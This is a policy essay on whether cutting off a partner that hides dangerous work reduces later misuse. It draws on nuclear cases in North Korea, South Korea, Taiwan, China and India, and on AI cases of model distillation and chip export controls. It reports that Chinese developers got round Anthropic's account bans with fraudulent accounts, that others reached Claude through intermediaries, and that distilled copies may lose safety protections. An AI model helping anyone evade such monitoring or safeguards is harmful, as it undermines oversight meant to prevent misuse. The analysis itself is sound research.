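# Cutting off a state or AI developer that hides risky work: does it reduce later misuse?

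## What can be withdrawn, and how to tell whether withdrawing it helped

In a cut-off, a supplier withdraws supply, access or oversight from a partner, meaning a state or company that depends on it for fuel, equipment, computing, money or technical help. If the supplier learns that the partner has been hiding dangerous work, such as a secret weapons programme, it can either stop, which denies the partner something it wants, or continue, which preserves some influence over the partner and some view of what it is doing.

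In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the consortium that supplied the country with fuel oil suspended deliveries from December. By the end of December, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea had begun cutting the seals and disabling the cameras at its nuclear site, and had ordered IAEA inspectors to leave.

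The AI company Anthropic faced a similar choice when it found three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on answers from its model, Claude. Anthropic bans such accounts, but acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that a new account replaces each one it closes.

A cut-off may be well deserved without making anyone safer. The outcome to measure is downstream misuse, meaning later harm done with the capability by the partner or by anyone who obtains it from the partner.

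### Supply, access and oversight

Supply means physical or financial inputs, such as reactor fuel, AI chips or aid. A cut-off stops future deliveries, but the partner keeps what it has already received. Access is permission to use something the supplier still holds, such as a model on its servers. The supplier can end access within hours, and the partner keeps only what it has already learned or copied. Oversight is inspection, audit, testing or reporting that lets an outsider see what the partner is doing.

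A chip counts as supply if a company buys it, and as access if the company rents time on it in someone else's data centre. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the gap this left in American export controls. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still use them remotely, and the Singapore firm Megaspeed is a suspect in this trade. In November, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to close the gap (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

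Withdrawing supplies often ends oversight too, because partners tend to accept oversight in return for supplies. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States undertook to set up a consortium that would provide new reactors and 500,000 metric tons of heating oil a year (Kerr, 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*). When the oil stopped, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department told the IAEA that the freeze had depended on the oil, and asked it to remove its seals and cameras from every nuclear facility in the country (Ri, 2002, *Letter from the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea*).

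This did not follow legally. The IAEA held that monitoring the freeze was only part of what North Korea already owed under an older safeguards agreement, which had nothing to do with oil. But the inspectors were working in North Korea, and they had to leave. The supply of reactors also depended on safeguards, because the consortium could not deliver key components until North Korea fully complied with the older agreement.

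The same problem arose more slowly at India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay. The United States had agreed to supply all of the station's fuel, and India had agreed to use no other, according to The American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. The arrangement was due to end in 1993. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief written nine years earlier, reports that India claimed the right to use the plutonium in the station's spent fuel for any purpose, including weapons, once the fuel supply stopped. The brief disputes this claim. Still, a supplier that expects its customer to reason this way has to consider that ending fuel deliveries may also end its control over everything it has already delivered.

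An AI vendor's ability to monitor its customers depends even more directly on serving them. Anthropic traced the three campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and similar signs, and it caught MiniMax's while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Banning an account ends the requests from that account, and the vendor must then find the same customer again under another name. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relays reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance have reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

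### Enrichment, reprocessing and safeguards

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and outsiders watch the production of these materials more closely than any other step in building one. According to Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, this is because enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large plants, whereas a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory.

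Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of it, and weapons typically use around 90 per cent. The fuel for Tarapur contained at most 2.7 per cent, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, a ruling by the US nuclear regulator on export licences. At that level, most of the sorting needed for a bomb is already done. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 2.7 per cent means removing roughly 740 of the other atoms, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing only about 250 more. This is why suppliers have generally preferred to sell finished fuel rather than see a customer build its own enrichment plant, even for peaceful use.

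As a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the spent fuel. A White House staff document, the U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Domestic Council and National Security Council Staffs*, records growing American worry about reprocessing after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Spent fuel also remains after a cut-off. Stopping oil shipments to North Korea did not remove the roughly 8,000 irradiated rods in the pond whose seals it broke in December 2002. The agency's director, quoted in IAEA (2002), said the rods contained "a significant amount of plutonium".

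The IAEA uses accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It compares the state's reports with the material its inspectors find, and uses tamper-proof seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust because a particle too small to see can show how enriched the uranium is, according to Georgia Tech. The model agreement, quoted by IALANA, a lawyers' association opposed to nuclear arms, aims to detect diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection.

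This oversight works best on activities a state has declared. Safeguards largely missed Iraq's extensive clandestine nuclear programme until 1991, and the IAEA afterwards gained wider inspection rights through a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol. The IAEA says it can give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear work only if the state has both the Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. In North Korea, inspectors could monitor the frozen reactor well but had no view of the suspected enrichment programme. A supplier considering a cut-off in such a case has to decide how much partial oversight is worth.

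### Chips, models and distillation

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material because both are scarce physical inputs that governments can track and withhold. The comparison is weaker in other respects, and Hatz lists the usual objections: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the development. The most important difference for cut-offs may be that a stolen model, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied and run in any number of places.

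Developers train a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of the day, on large numbers of specialised chips. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers answers requests over the internet, so it can log what customers ask and refuse to serve them. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model, and the developer can't take the weights back or log how people use them.

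Distillation lets a developer get some of what closed weights protect. The developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, then trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic described three distillation campaigns by other companies, in which it counted more than 16 million exchanges, most of them MiniMax's. It argues that the resulting copies are unlikely to keep the original's protections against helping with, say, biological weapons, and that releasing them openly would spread such abilities beyond any government's control. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so it has an interest in how this danger is judged, but the mechanism it describes is plausible.

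Outside testing is the closest thing AI has to nuclear inspection. A government institute or independent laboratory tests whether a model will, for instance, help someone break into a computer network, and how easily a determined user can get past its safeguards. The tester generally needs the developer's cooperation to do this properly. Each test also covers only one version of one model, and the developer may have others that it hasn't shown to anyone.

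### The comparison that matters

A cut-off helps if later harm is lower than it would have been had the relationship continued. Only one of these outcomes happens, so the analyst has to estimate the other.

It helps to break the quantity up. Over a given period, and leaving out ways in which the parties affect one another, expected harm is roughly

H = sum over all parties of (chance of having the capability) × (chance of misusing it, given possession) × (damage if misused).

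The parties include the partner, anyone who might get the capability from it, and any onlooker who is deciding whether to hide something similar.

H(stay) is easy to get wrong, because staying means continuing with the partner as it is after the discovery, not as it was before. For North Korea in 2002, that meant a plutonium programme under seal and, if American intelligence was right, an enrichment programme that no inspector had seen. Even the existence of the enrichment programme was in doubt. Kerr reports that American officials heard an outright admission, while North Korean officials told a visiting journalist that they had claimed only to be entitled to nuclear weapons. Discovery can also change the partner's plans by itself. Allison and Herzog note that a state hiding its programme may start racing openly for a bomb once it fears exposure. It might do so whether or not anyone cuts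 off its oil.

In AI, the closest existing measure is "uplift", which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Measuring a ban's effect requires a different baseline, because a banned hacker may switch to another vendor or to an open-weight model. The ban then prevents only the extra harm the hacker would have done with the original tool compared with its replacement. Counting the whole uplift as harm prevented would make almost any ban look effective.

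Measuring only capability is probably the most common error in judging a cut-off, since centrifuges and test scores are easier to count than intentions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off lowers the partner's chance of getting a capability from 60 to 30 per cent, but leaves it so short of money and allies that its chance of using or selling the capability, if it gets it, rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The overall chance of misuse has risen from 6 to 9 per cent, even though the cut-off looks like a success when judged by capability alone. Looking only at capability can also mislead people about which control failed. Anthropic attributes much of the quick progress of Chinese developers to distillation from American models. If so, the failure was in controlling access to those models, and the progress does not prove, as many people think, that chip controls do not work.

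Another error is to look only at the party that was cut off. If a cut-off deters five other governments from starting a programme, that party's own history won't show the benefit. The harm can also occur elsewhere, as it did when Pakistan's enrichment technology reached other countries through the network of the engineer A. Q. Khan. There is also a selection effect, because suppliers carry out penalties mostly against partners that the threat had already failed to deter.

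Whether a withdrawal seems to have helped also depends on when it is assessed. North Korea reported its first nuclear test in October 2006, almost four years after oil shipments to it stopped. IAEA inspectors returned in July 2007 to confirm a shutdown, then left again in April 2009. Assessments made in 2003, 2007 and 2009 would therefore have reached different conclusions.

Cut-offs can also remove the evidence needed to judge whether they helped. Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go*, written after the inspectors had left North Korea, calls information about the country's next steps "totally unconfirmed". A lack of reports after a cut-off might mean that the dangerous work has stopped, or only that outsiders can no longer see it.

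### How a cut-off can change later harm

Seven effects could move H(cut) above or below H(stay):

- Deterrence: the partner, or someone watching, gives up hidden work for fear of losing the relationship. The threat does most of this, but carrying it out once may make the next threat easier to believe.
- Delay: the partner gets the capability later, or gets less of it. How much this is worth depends on what others do with the time.
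- Substitution: the partner builds the missing input at home or finds another supplier. Sometimes the old supplier arranges the replacement. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* describes how Washington, by late 1979, had settled on France to take over its fuel commitments to India.
- Lost leverage: a supplier that has withheld everything has nothing left to threaten. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, authorised another 39,718 kilograms of enriched uranium for Tarapur six years after India's nuclear explosion, and ThePrint quotes the president's judgment that withholding it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation aims.
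- Onward transfer: the partner sells, leaks or openly releases the capability. It may have less reason to hold back once it has no relationship to protect.
- Lost sight: inspectors leave or accounts close, and outsiders learn of the next dangerous step late or never.
- Changed incentives to disclose: North Korea lost its oil after what the United States took to be an admission. A partner that expects confession to cost it everything has good reason to deny, and one that expects concealment to cost more has some reason to come forward.

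## Threatening a cut-off before it happens

A supplier can deter hidden work by threatening a cut-off without carrying it out. If the threat works, the partner drops the hidden work, supply continues and the inspectors stay. Outsiders rarely hear about these successes, while failed threats tend to end in public penalties, so threats look less useful than they are.

### The partner's calculation

Suppose a partner is considering a secret programme. Let V be what the programme is worth to it, after paying for the work itself, and C what it would lose if supply stopped. Let p be the chance that the supplier finds out and cuts it off if it goes ahead, and q the chance that the supplier cuts it off even if it holds back. Going ahead is then worth V − pC, and holding back is worth −qC. The partner goes ahead if

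V > (p − q) × C.

Suppose two partners each value a programme at 20, in invented units. One relies on the supplier for most of its fuel and credit, and would lose 100 in a cut-off. The other makes most of what it needs and would lose 15.

| What the partners expect of the supplier | (p − q) × C, dependent partner | (p − q) × C, self-sufficient partner | Who goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seldom acts (p = 0.15, q = 0.05) | 10 | 1.5 | Both |
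| It usually acts, but only against hidden work (p = 0.6, q = 0.1) | 50 | 7.5 | The self-sufficient partner |
| It usually acts, whatever the partner does (p = 0.6, q = 0.5) | 10 | 1.5 | Both |

The dependent partner backs down once the gap between p and q exceeds 0.2. The self-sufficient partner would go ahead even if a cut-off were certain, because it would lose 15 to gain 20.

The selection effect arises in the middle row. If ten partners of each kind face that threat, the ten dependent ones hold back and the ten self-sufficient ones go ahead. The supplier catches and punishes six of those who go ahead, and none of the six stops. Someone who looked only at the six penalties would conclude that cut-offs never work, even though the threat prevented ten of the twenty programmes.

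Once the supplier has cut off the fuel, the loss gives the partner a reason to stop only if it expects to get the fuel back.

### Miller's study of nuclear programmes

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested this reasoning in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and histories of South Korea and Taiwan. He compared the periods before and after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring penalties for states that broke non-proliferation rules and the United States began to impose them regularly. If the reasoning is right, states that depended heavily on the United States should have become less likely to start weapons programmes from then on.

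Miller found that the threat of sanctions deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but that in the same years sanctions failed to halt programmes already under way. His dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, concludes that the deterrent effect largely accounts for the fall in new programmes. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq did after 1980, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him. A coding that Miller used in later work adds Syria, in 2000. None of the three depended much on the United States.

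Sanctions that were imposed have a much worse record. In his 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller counted three successes in 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of four scholars who reviewed the book for Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), compares this figure to a count of speeding tickets, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down. He explains that some sanctions still succeed because a state may start a programme when it underestimates how likely or how damaging sanctions will be, then give in when it learns otherwise. South Korea and Taiwan started before Congress had passed its laws, and Iran and Iraq met broader international sanctions than they had expected.

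Research other than Miller's is consistent with this. Daniel Drezner made a similar selection argument about economic sanctions in general in 2003. Kaplow (2015) found that among states pursuing nuclear weapons, those whose treaty memberships show more support for non-proliferation are less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their facilities. This could be because the threat of penalties had already stopped the more supportive states, but it could also be because governments are more lenient towards states they trust.

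### Objections to the study

The late 1970s are an awkward dividing line because much else changed in that decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Fuhrmann points out that a variable for the years after 1970 would overlap so much with Miller's variable for the years after 1976 that it would be hard to include both. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, with the treaty already in force. He also finds that dependence on the United States still matters after controlling for which states had ratified the treaty. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the treaty alone explains the change after 1976, but it leaves open Fuhrmann's other suggestion, that the treaty made the threat of sanctions more believable.

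Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, raises a similar problem. In the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limited what they would sell. She suggests that would-be proliferators may have given up because they could no longer buy the equipment. Miller answers that export limits should have affected everyone, yet since the late 1970s no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme, while several others have. I think this is the strongest evidence for his view in the exchange.

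Jayita Sarkar doubts that the exporters were so disciplined, since European governments were still selling sensitive technology in the 1970s. Miller replies that he knows of no clear case of a European state exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology after 1980. But this also supports Macdonald's argument, because it means equipment became harder to buy at about the time the threat became credible.

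Sarkar also notes that President Carter kept supplying fuel to India after the 1978 law, and that the United States overlooked Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven, but argues that the United States threatened and punished far more often after 1964 than before. Both accounts can be right, because each exception lowers p only for partners that think they are too useful to punish.

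Macdonald's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Miller mostly infers what governments believed from what they did. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed American threats and carried on anyway, because it expected to keep the work hidden or feared that the United States would abandon it regardless. Miller agrees that the book needed more evidence from inside these governments.

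Another, simpler possible explanation is that by 1980 many of the countries that wanted a bomb and had some prospect of building one had already tried, so fewer were left to start. The sample includes only a dozen or so programmes, too few to determine statistically how much each explanation contributed to the decline. The individual cases can at least show whether officials made the calculation that the theory assumes.

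### South Korea's reprocessing plant

In 1970 the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. The country's ruler, Park Chung-hee, feared that Washington would eventually abandon him, and he launched a secret nuclear weapons programme. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified papers edited by Burr (2017), documents the American side of what followed.

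By late 1974 American officials knew that Seoul was negotiating to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France. They estimated that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980. It was still early enough that stopping the programme meant cancelling a purchase rather than closing a working plant. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised a "direct, early, and firm" approach.

South Korea wanted nuclear power to reduce its reliance on imported oil, and it needed American equipment, fuel and credit to get it. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* describes a proposed message to Seoul. The embassy would point out that the French plant could jeopardise American nuclear help, especially a pending loan for a second power reactor, Kori-2. It would ask the Koreans not to proceed and offer some support in return. A later memo, held by the National Security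 Archive, proposed a blunter warning that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits if Seoul went ahead. The threat was easy to make because the United States had not yet lent the money.

Two other suppliers closed off South Korea's alternatives. Canada had made ratifying the NPT a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, and Seoul ratified in April 1975. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), Canada also threatened to block South Korea's power reactors unless Seoul gave up the reprocessing plant. A French official told the Americans that France would not object to losing the sale of the reprocessing plant if someone compensated the company building it. To avoid looking like a commercial rival, the State Department stressed in a telegram that it had no wish to keep France out of the rest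 of the Korean nuclear market.

Seoul refused at first. On 8 September 1975 the acting foreign minister told Sneider that the plant was for study and research, and that Japan was doing the same thing. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter. An American official replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called this point "devastating" and conceded that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted.

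South Korea did cancel, and pursued nuclear research with the United States instead. It kept its reactors, which remained under international safeguards because of its NPT membership. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits American pressure and help from the other two suppliers, Canada and France. Burr notes that serious worries about South Korea's nuclear work returned later.

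How much the threat achieved depends on how badly Park wanted the bomb. Choi (2014) argues in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* that South Korean leaders also used the programme in their dealings with Washington. If it was partly a bargaining tool, V was lower than it looked, and a smaller threat might have been enough.

### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same model as the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that Taiwan's reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Like South Korea, Taiwan still needed a way to separate the plutonium. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) follows the American effort to keep Taiwan from getting one. In 1973 an American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Taiwan's foreign minister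 said that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of buying a reprocessing plant.

In mid-1976, American embassies picked up signs that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. In September, the United States demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island, and within days Taiwan promised in writing to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo repeated the promise to the American ambassador. He later offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme.

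Early in 1977 American and IAEA inspectors found more suspicious activity at Taiwan's main nuclear research institute, and the United States demanded that the institute turn its research towards power generation. Miller cites an account of a meeting that year at which most of the Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Their reasoning resembles the calculation in the inequality, although Miller's source for the meeting is a master's thesis.

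Chiang gave way in April. President Carter's national security adviser told Carter that Taiwan had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material, according to the Taipei Times (2007), which cites the declassified papers. The United States also made Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities, return separated plutonium that America had supplied, and accept extra verification, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. American scientists kept working with Taiwanese scientists on permitted projects, partly to monitor them.

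These arrangements were soon needed. In 1978 an American team found signs of secret uranium enrichment, and Chiang had to promise again that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Ten years later Taiwan was building another secret plutonium facility. The United States learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant and deputy director of the research institute, who left for America in January 1988. Chiang died the same month. The Reagan administration used the evidence and the change of leader to press the new president, Lee Teng-hui, according to ABC 17 News. Taiwan stopped building the facility and shut down the reactor, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that March. It also handed over its heavy water, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush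 With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). Burr reports that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium.

Pressure closed facilities each time, but officials in Taiwan remained interested in a bomb. The United States had to keep checking, and it could because Taiwan still wanted the relationship. An essay from the National Security Archive describes Taiwan as relatively transparent to American and international authorities, with members of its elite passing on information. If Washington had stopped supplying fuel in 1977, it would probably have lost much of that access, along with its means of enforcing Taiwan's next promise.

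### Fuel or protection

Both countries also relied on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to credit the threat to nuclear supply alone. Miller himself says that threats to withdraw protection and foreign aid played a key role. Gene Gerzhoy goes further in his 2015 article on West Germany, *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*. He argues that West German leaders doubted American protection and wanted their own bomb, but gave up that goal because the United States threatened to abandon them militarily otherwise. He thinks such threats work when the ally depends on its protector and believes that the protection will continue if it complies. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the allies that scholars think American policy coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programmes.

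The main rival explanation is that allies give up the bomb because they trust their protector, and that threats are secondary. South Korea's history gives this some support, since Park's programme followed a withdrawal of American troops. It also suggests that threatening to withdraw protection is risky, because an ally that fears being left alone has more reason to want a bomb. The threat therefore raises V as well as C. A threat to withhold reactor credits has little or none of this drawback.

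### What a threat needs

The partner has to depend on something it cannot easily replace. Suppliers can sometimes create this dependence. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme partly to make plutonium for weapons, but came to rely on American heavy water and then American enriched fuel. Miller notes that the United States kept enriched uranium cheap in this period to encourage countries to choose reactors that used it.

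The supplier also has to find out in time. Dependence helps, because a partner that buys equipment abroad gives outsiders more to watch. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. Underestimates made up 14.8 per cent of the assessments for countries with power reactors built or under construction, and 51.5 per cent for the others. But overestimates were more common for countries with reactors, at 48.1 per cent against 15.2 per cent. A supplier that often overestimates weapons work may punish partners that have complied, which raises q and weakens its threat.

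A credible threat requires both a record of punishment and a partner who believes that stopping will spare it. South Africa faced sanctions over both its nuclear programme and apartheid, and its leaders concluded that giving up the bomb would not end the sanctions. Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has since made this problem much worse. Iraq dismantled its programmes after 1991 but remained under sanctions until the United States overthrew its government. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped to topple Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although the evidence indicated that Iran was complying. In the inequality, q has been rising towards p, as in the bottom row of the table, where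 even the dependent partner goes ahead.

Miller recommends prompt and meaningful relief for states that comply, and closer consultation with Congress so that a later administration is less likely to reverse the deal. Other states may also be growing less dependent on the United States. Miller (2024) argues that America has less to withhold because its share of the civilian nuclear market is shrinking.

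It is hard to tell from public evidence whether any AI developer has stopped hidden work because of a threat alone. Neither a company that gave in to a private warning nor its supplier would have much reason to announce it. Many of the American documents on South Korea became public only decades later. In its dispute with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Anthropic banned accounts and found new ones replacing them, so that case is not an example of a threat working on its own. When accounts are that easy to replace, C is small, and even a very credible threat will not achieve much.

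A closer parallel would be a developer that rents most of its computing from one company, learns that the company has discovered an undeclared training run, and ends the run to keep its contract. The company would then have to make sure that the work had stopped and not just moved to another building, as the United States had to do in Taiwan.

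## Cutting nuclear supply: delay, new suppliers and home-built plants

When a threat fails and the supplier stops deliveries, the partner has to buy the missing input elsewhere, make it at home or give up. How long it takes to replace the input depends on what the supplier withheld, how many others can provide it and how far the programme had advanced. Whether the cutoff makes anyone safer also depends on whether inspectors have the right to inspect the replacement.

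Except in India's case, the suppliers of the programmes discussed here had known about the weapons work for years or had even agreed to help with it. These cases are therefore better evidence of how losing supply affects a programme than of how a partner reacts to being found out.

### The Soviet break with China

Mao Zedong asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954. Khrushchev said that Soviet weapons already protected China, and offered a small research reactor instead. By 1957 he needed Mao's support more, having just defeated senior colleagues who wanted to remove him. Shen and Xia (2012), who used Chinese and Russian archives, conclude that he gave Mao nuclear technology in return for that support. On 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union agreed to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for a uranium enrichment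 plant, and the uranium compound needed to start the plant up.

China received much of the Soviet Union's nuclear help before relations between the two soured. China's Institute of Physics had about 60 nuclear physicists when a Soviet team came to train them in May 1957. When the team's leader left in November 1959, it had 6,000, according to a former head of the institute. A Soviet-designed research reactor was running by 1958. But Moscow let its experts lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and it withheld the technology for the diffusion barrier, the fine-pored membrane that separates uranium isotopes in a gaseous diffusion plant.

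In August 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, which then had to support China publicly. During the crisis the Chinese recovered an unexploded American air-to-air missile. They were slow to hand it over to the Soviets, and when they did, its heat-seeking sensor was missing. Khrushchev decided to hold back the model bomb. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for it and then found fault with the storeroom, while the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons.

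Moscow refused in a letter of 20 June 1959. It wrote that delivering the bomb could wreck its talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban, and proposed to return to the matter in two years. It argued that China would lose nothing by waiting, because China needed at least that long to produce the material for a bomb. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant this only as a warning, since he continued to send missile specialists and other military help. But the Chinese leaders took it as a reason never to depend on him again. In July, Premier Zhou Enlai told the nuclear ministry to start from the beginning and build a bomb within eight years. China later named the project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

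The Soviet Union withdrew its people the following summer. They left the Institute of Atomic Energy in June 1960 and the Lanzhou enrichment plant in July, and by 23 August none remained in the Chinese nuclear industry. They took important blueprints, though some left documents behind for their colleagues. Of the 30 industrial projects that Moscow had promised to help build, nine were complete in September and another nine had shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The missile programme suffered less because it had already received Soviet samples and training. China launched its first short-range ballistic missile that November and exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964.

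It is unclear how much time China lost. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal hampered the programme and may have postponed the test, but they do not say by how long. A rough upper limit is a little over three years. If China needed at least two more years to make bomb material, as the Soviet letter stated, it could hardly have tested before mid-1961 even with full Soviet help. The lower limit is close to zero. In June 1958, while Soviet aid was still flowing, Mao told his commanders that China could make atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles with ten years of effort. China tested an atomic bomb five years and four months after the letter, well within Zhou's eight years.

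A paper published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that the Sino-Soviet split helped China's nuclear programme by putting it on a successful path that it would probably not have found while relying on Moscow. There is some support for this, because Zhou had the ministry shrink some of its work to concentrate on the most urgent problems. But the work it concentrated on was built on Soviet help. China had signed six agreements with Moscow covering everything from uranium mining to explosive testing, and Shen and Xia argue that it could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without them. By the time Moscow cut off its help, China had received most of what it could not have got elsewhere.

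Moscow also gave up influence. A secretary at the Soviet embassy, Aleksei Brezhnev, later called the decision a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the bomb and left Moscow with no leverage. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* describes how that leverage had secured China's public support for Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, even while China was working on its own weapons. But the leverage was already weakening by 1958, when Beijing did not reply to Moscow's request for support on a nuclear test ban.

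Soviet experts were also the only foreigners working inside the Chinese programme. The nuclear ministry had more than 1,000 of them according to Chinese sources, and 640 according to Russian sources. Even they did not see everything. According to a December 1959 report to the KGB, Chinese scientists had pressed a visiting Soviet academician for secrets while telling him little about their own laboratories.

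China may later have helped Pakistan towards the bomb. *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* (Rydell, 1999) cites a Washington Post report that by 1984 American officials had "some evidence" that China had given Pakistan a bomb design the year before. The Soviet Union had long since lost any means of discouraging such help, though it is far from certain that a surviving alliance would have prevented it.

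### India after 1974

In 1956 Canada sold India a research reactor, CIRUS, with no inspectors and on the sole condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. *CANDU or CANDON'T* (Bratt, 1998) quotes a Canadian official who admitted, "We knew that reactor was naked". The official's commercial colleagues insisted that India would otherwise buy elsewhere. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and described the explosion as peaceful.

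Canadian staff then stopped work on a power reactor they were helping to build in Rajasthan, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), a group that campaigns against nuclear power. By 1976 Canada had ended all nuclear assistance to India and Pakistan. It cancelled sales of heavy water, which reactors of this design need to run on natural uranium, and withheld spare parts and a generator. It also froze some loans and demanded early repayment of others. In 1978 the United States followed with a law that required a country to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection as a condition of supply. The American cut-off was less strict in practice, since fuel shipments to Tarapur continued, and the loss of Canadian engineering hurt India more.

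These are the reactors that matter most for judging the result:

| Reactor | Who built it | Running from | Capacity | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS (research) | Canada | 1960 | 40 MW of heat | None |
| Rajasthan-1 | Canada | 1973 | 100 MW of electricity | IAEA |
| Rajasthan-2 | Canada, then India alone | 1981 | 200 MW of electricity | IAEA |
| Dhruva (plutonium production) | India | 1985 | 100 MW of heat | None |
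| Eight power reactors at Madras, Kaiga and Tarapur | India | 1984 to 2011 | 2,350 MW of electricity in total | None |

The Rajasthan reactors give a crude measure of the delay. The first took ten years from order to operation and the second took fifteen. A second copy should be faster to build than the first, so losing Canadian help probably delayed that reactor by at least five years. The Tribune's *An end to 40 years of mistrust over nuclear aspirations* describes Indian scientists struggling for years to master the design on their own. According to The Hindu Business Line's *Nuclear power pipedream* (2002), India had 14 nuclear plants by December 2002, with a combined capacity of only 2,720 megawatts. Two or three large modern reactors have about the same capacity.

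Canada did not cause all of this slowness. Suppliers reopened trade with India in 2008, but the Indian government still cut its target for 2020 from 20,000 megawatts to 14,600, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*.

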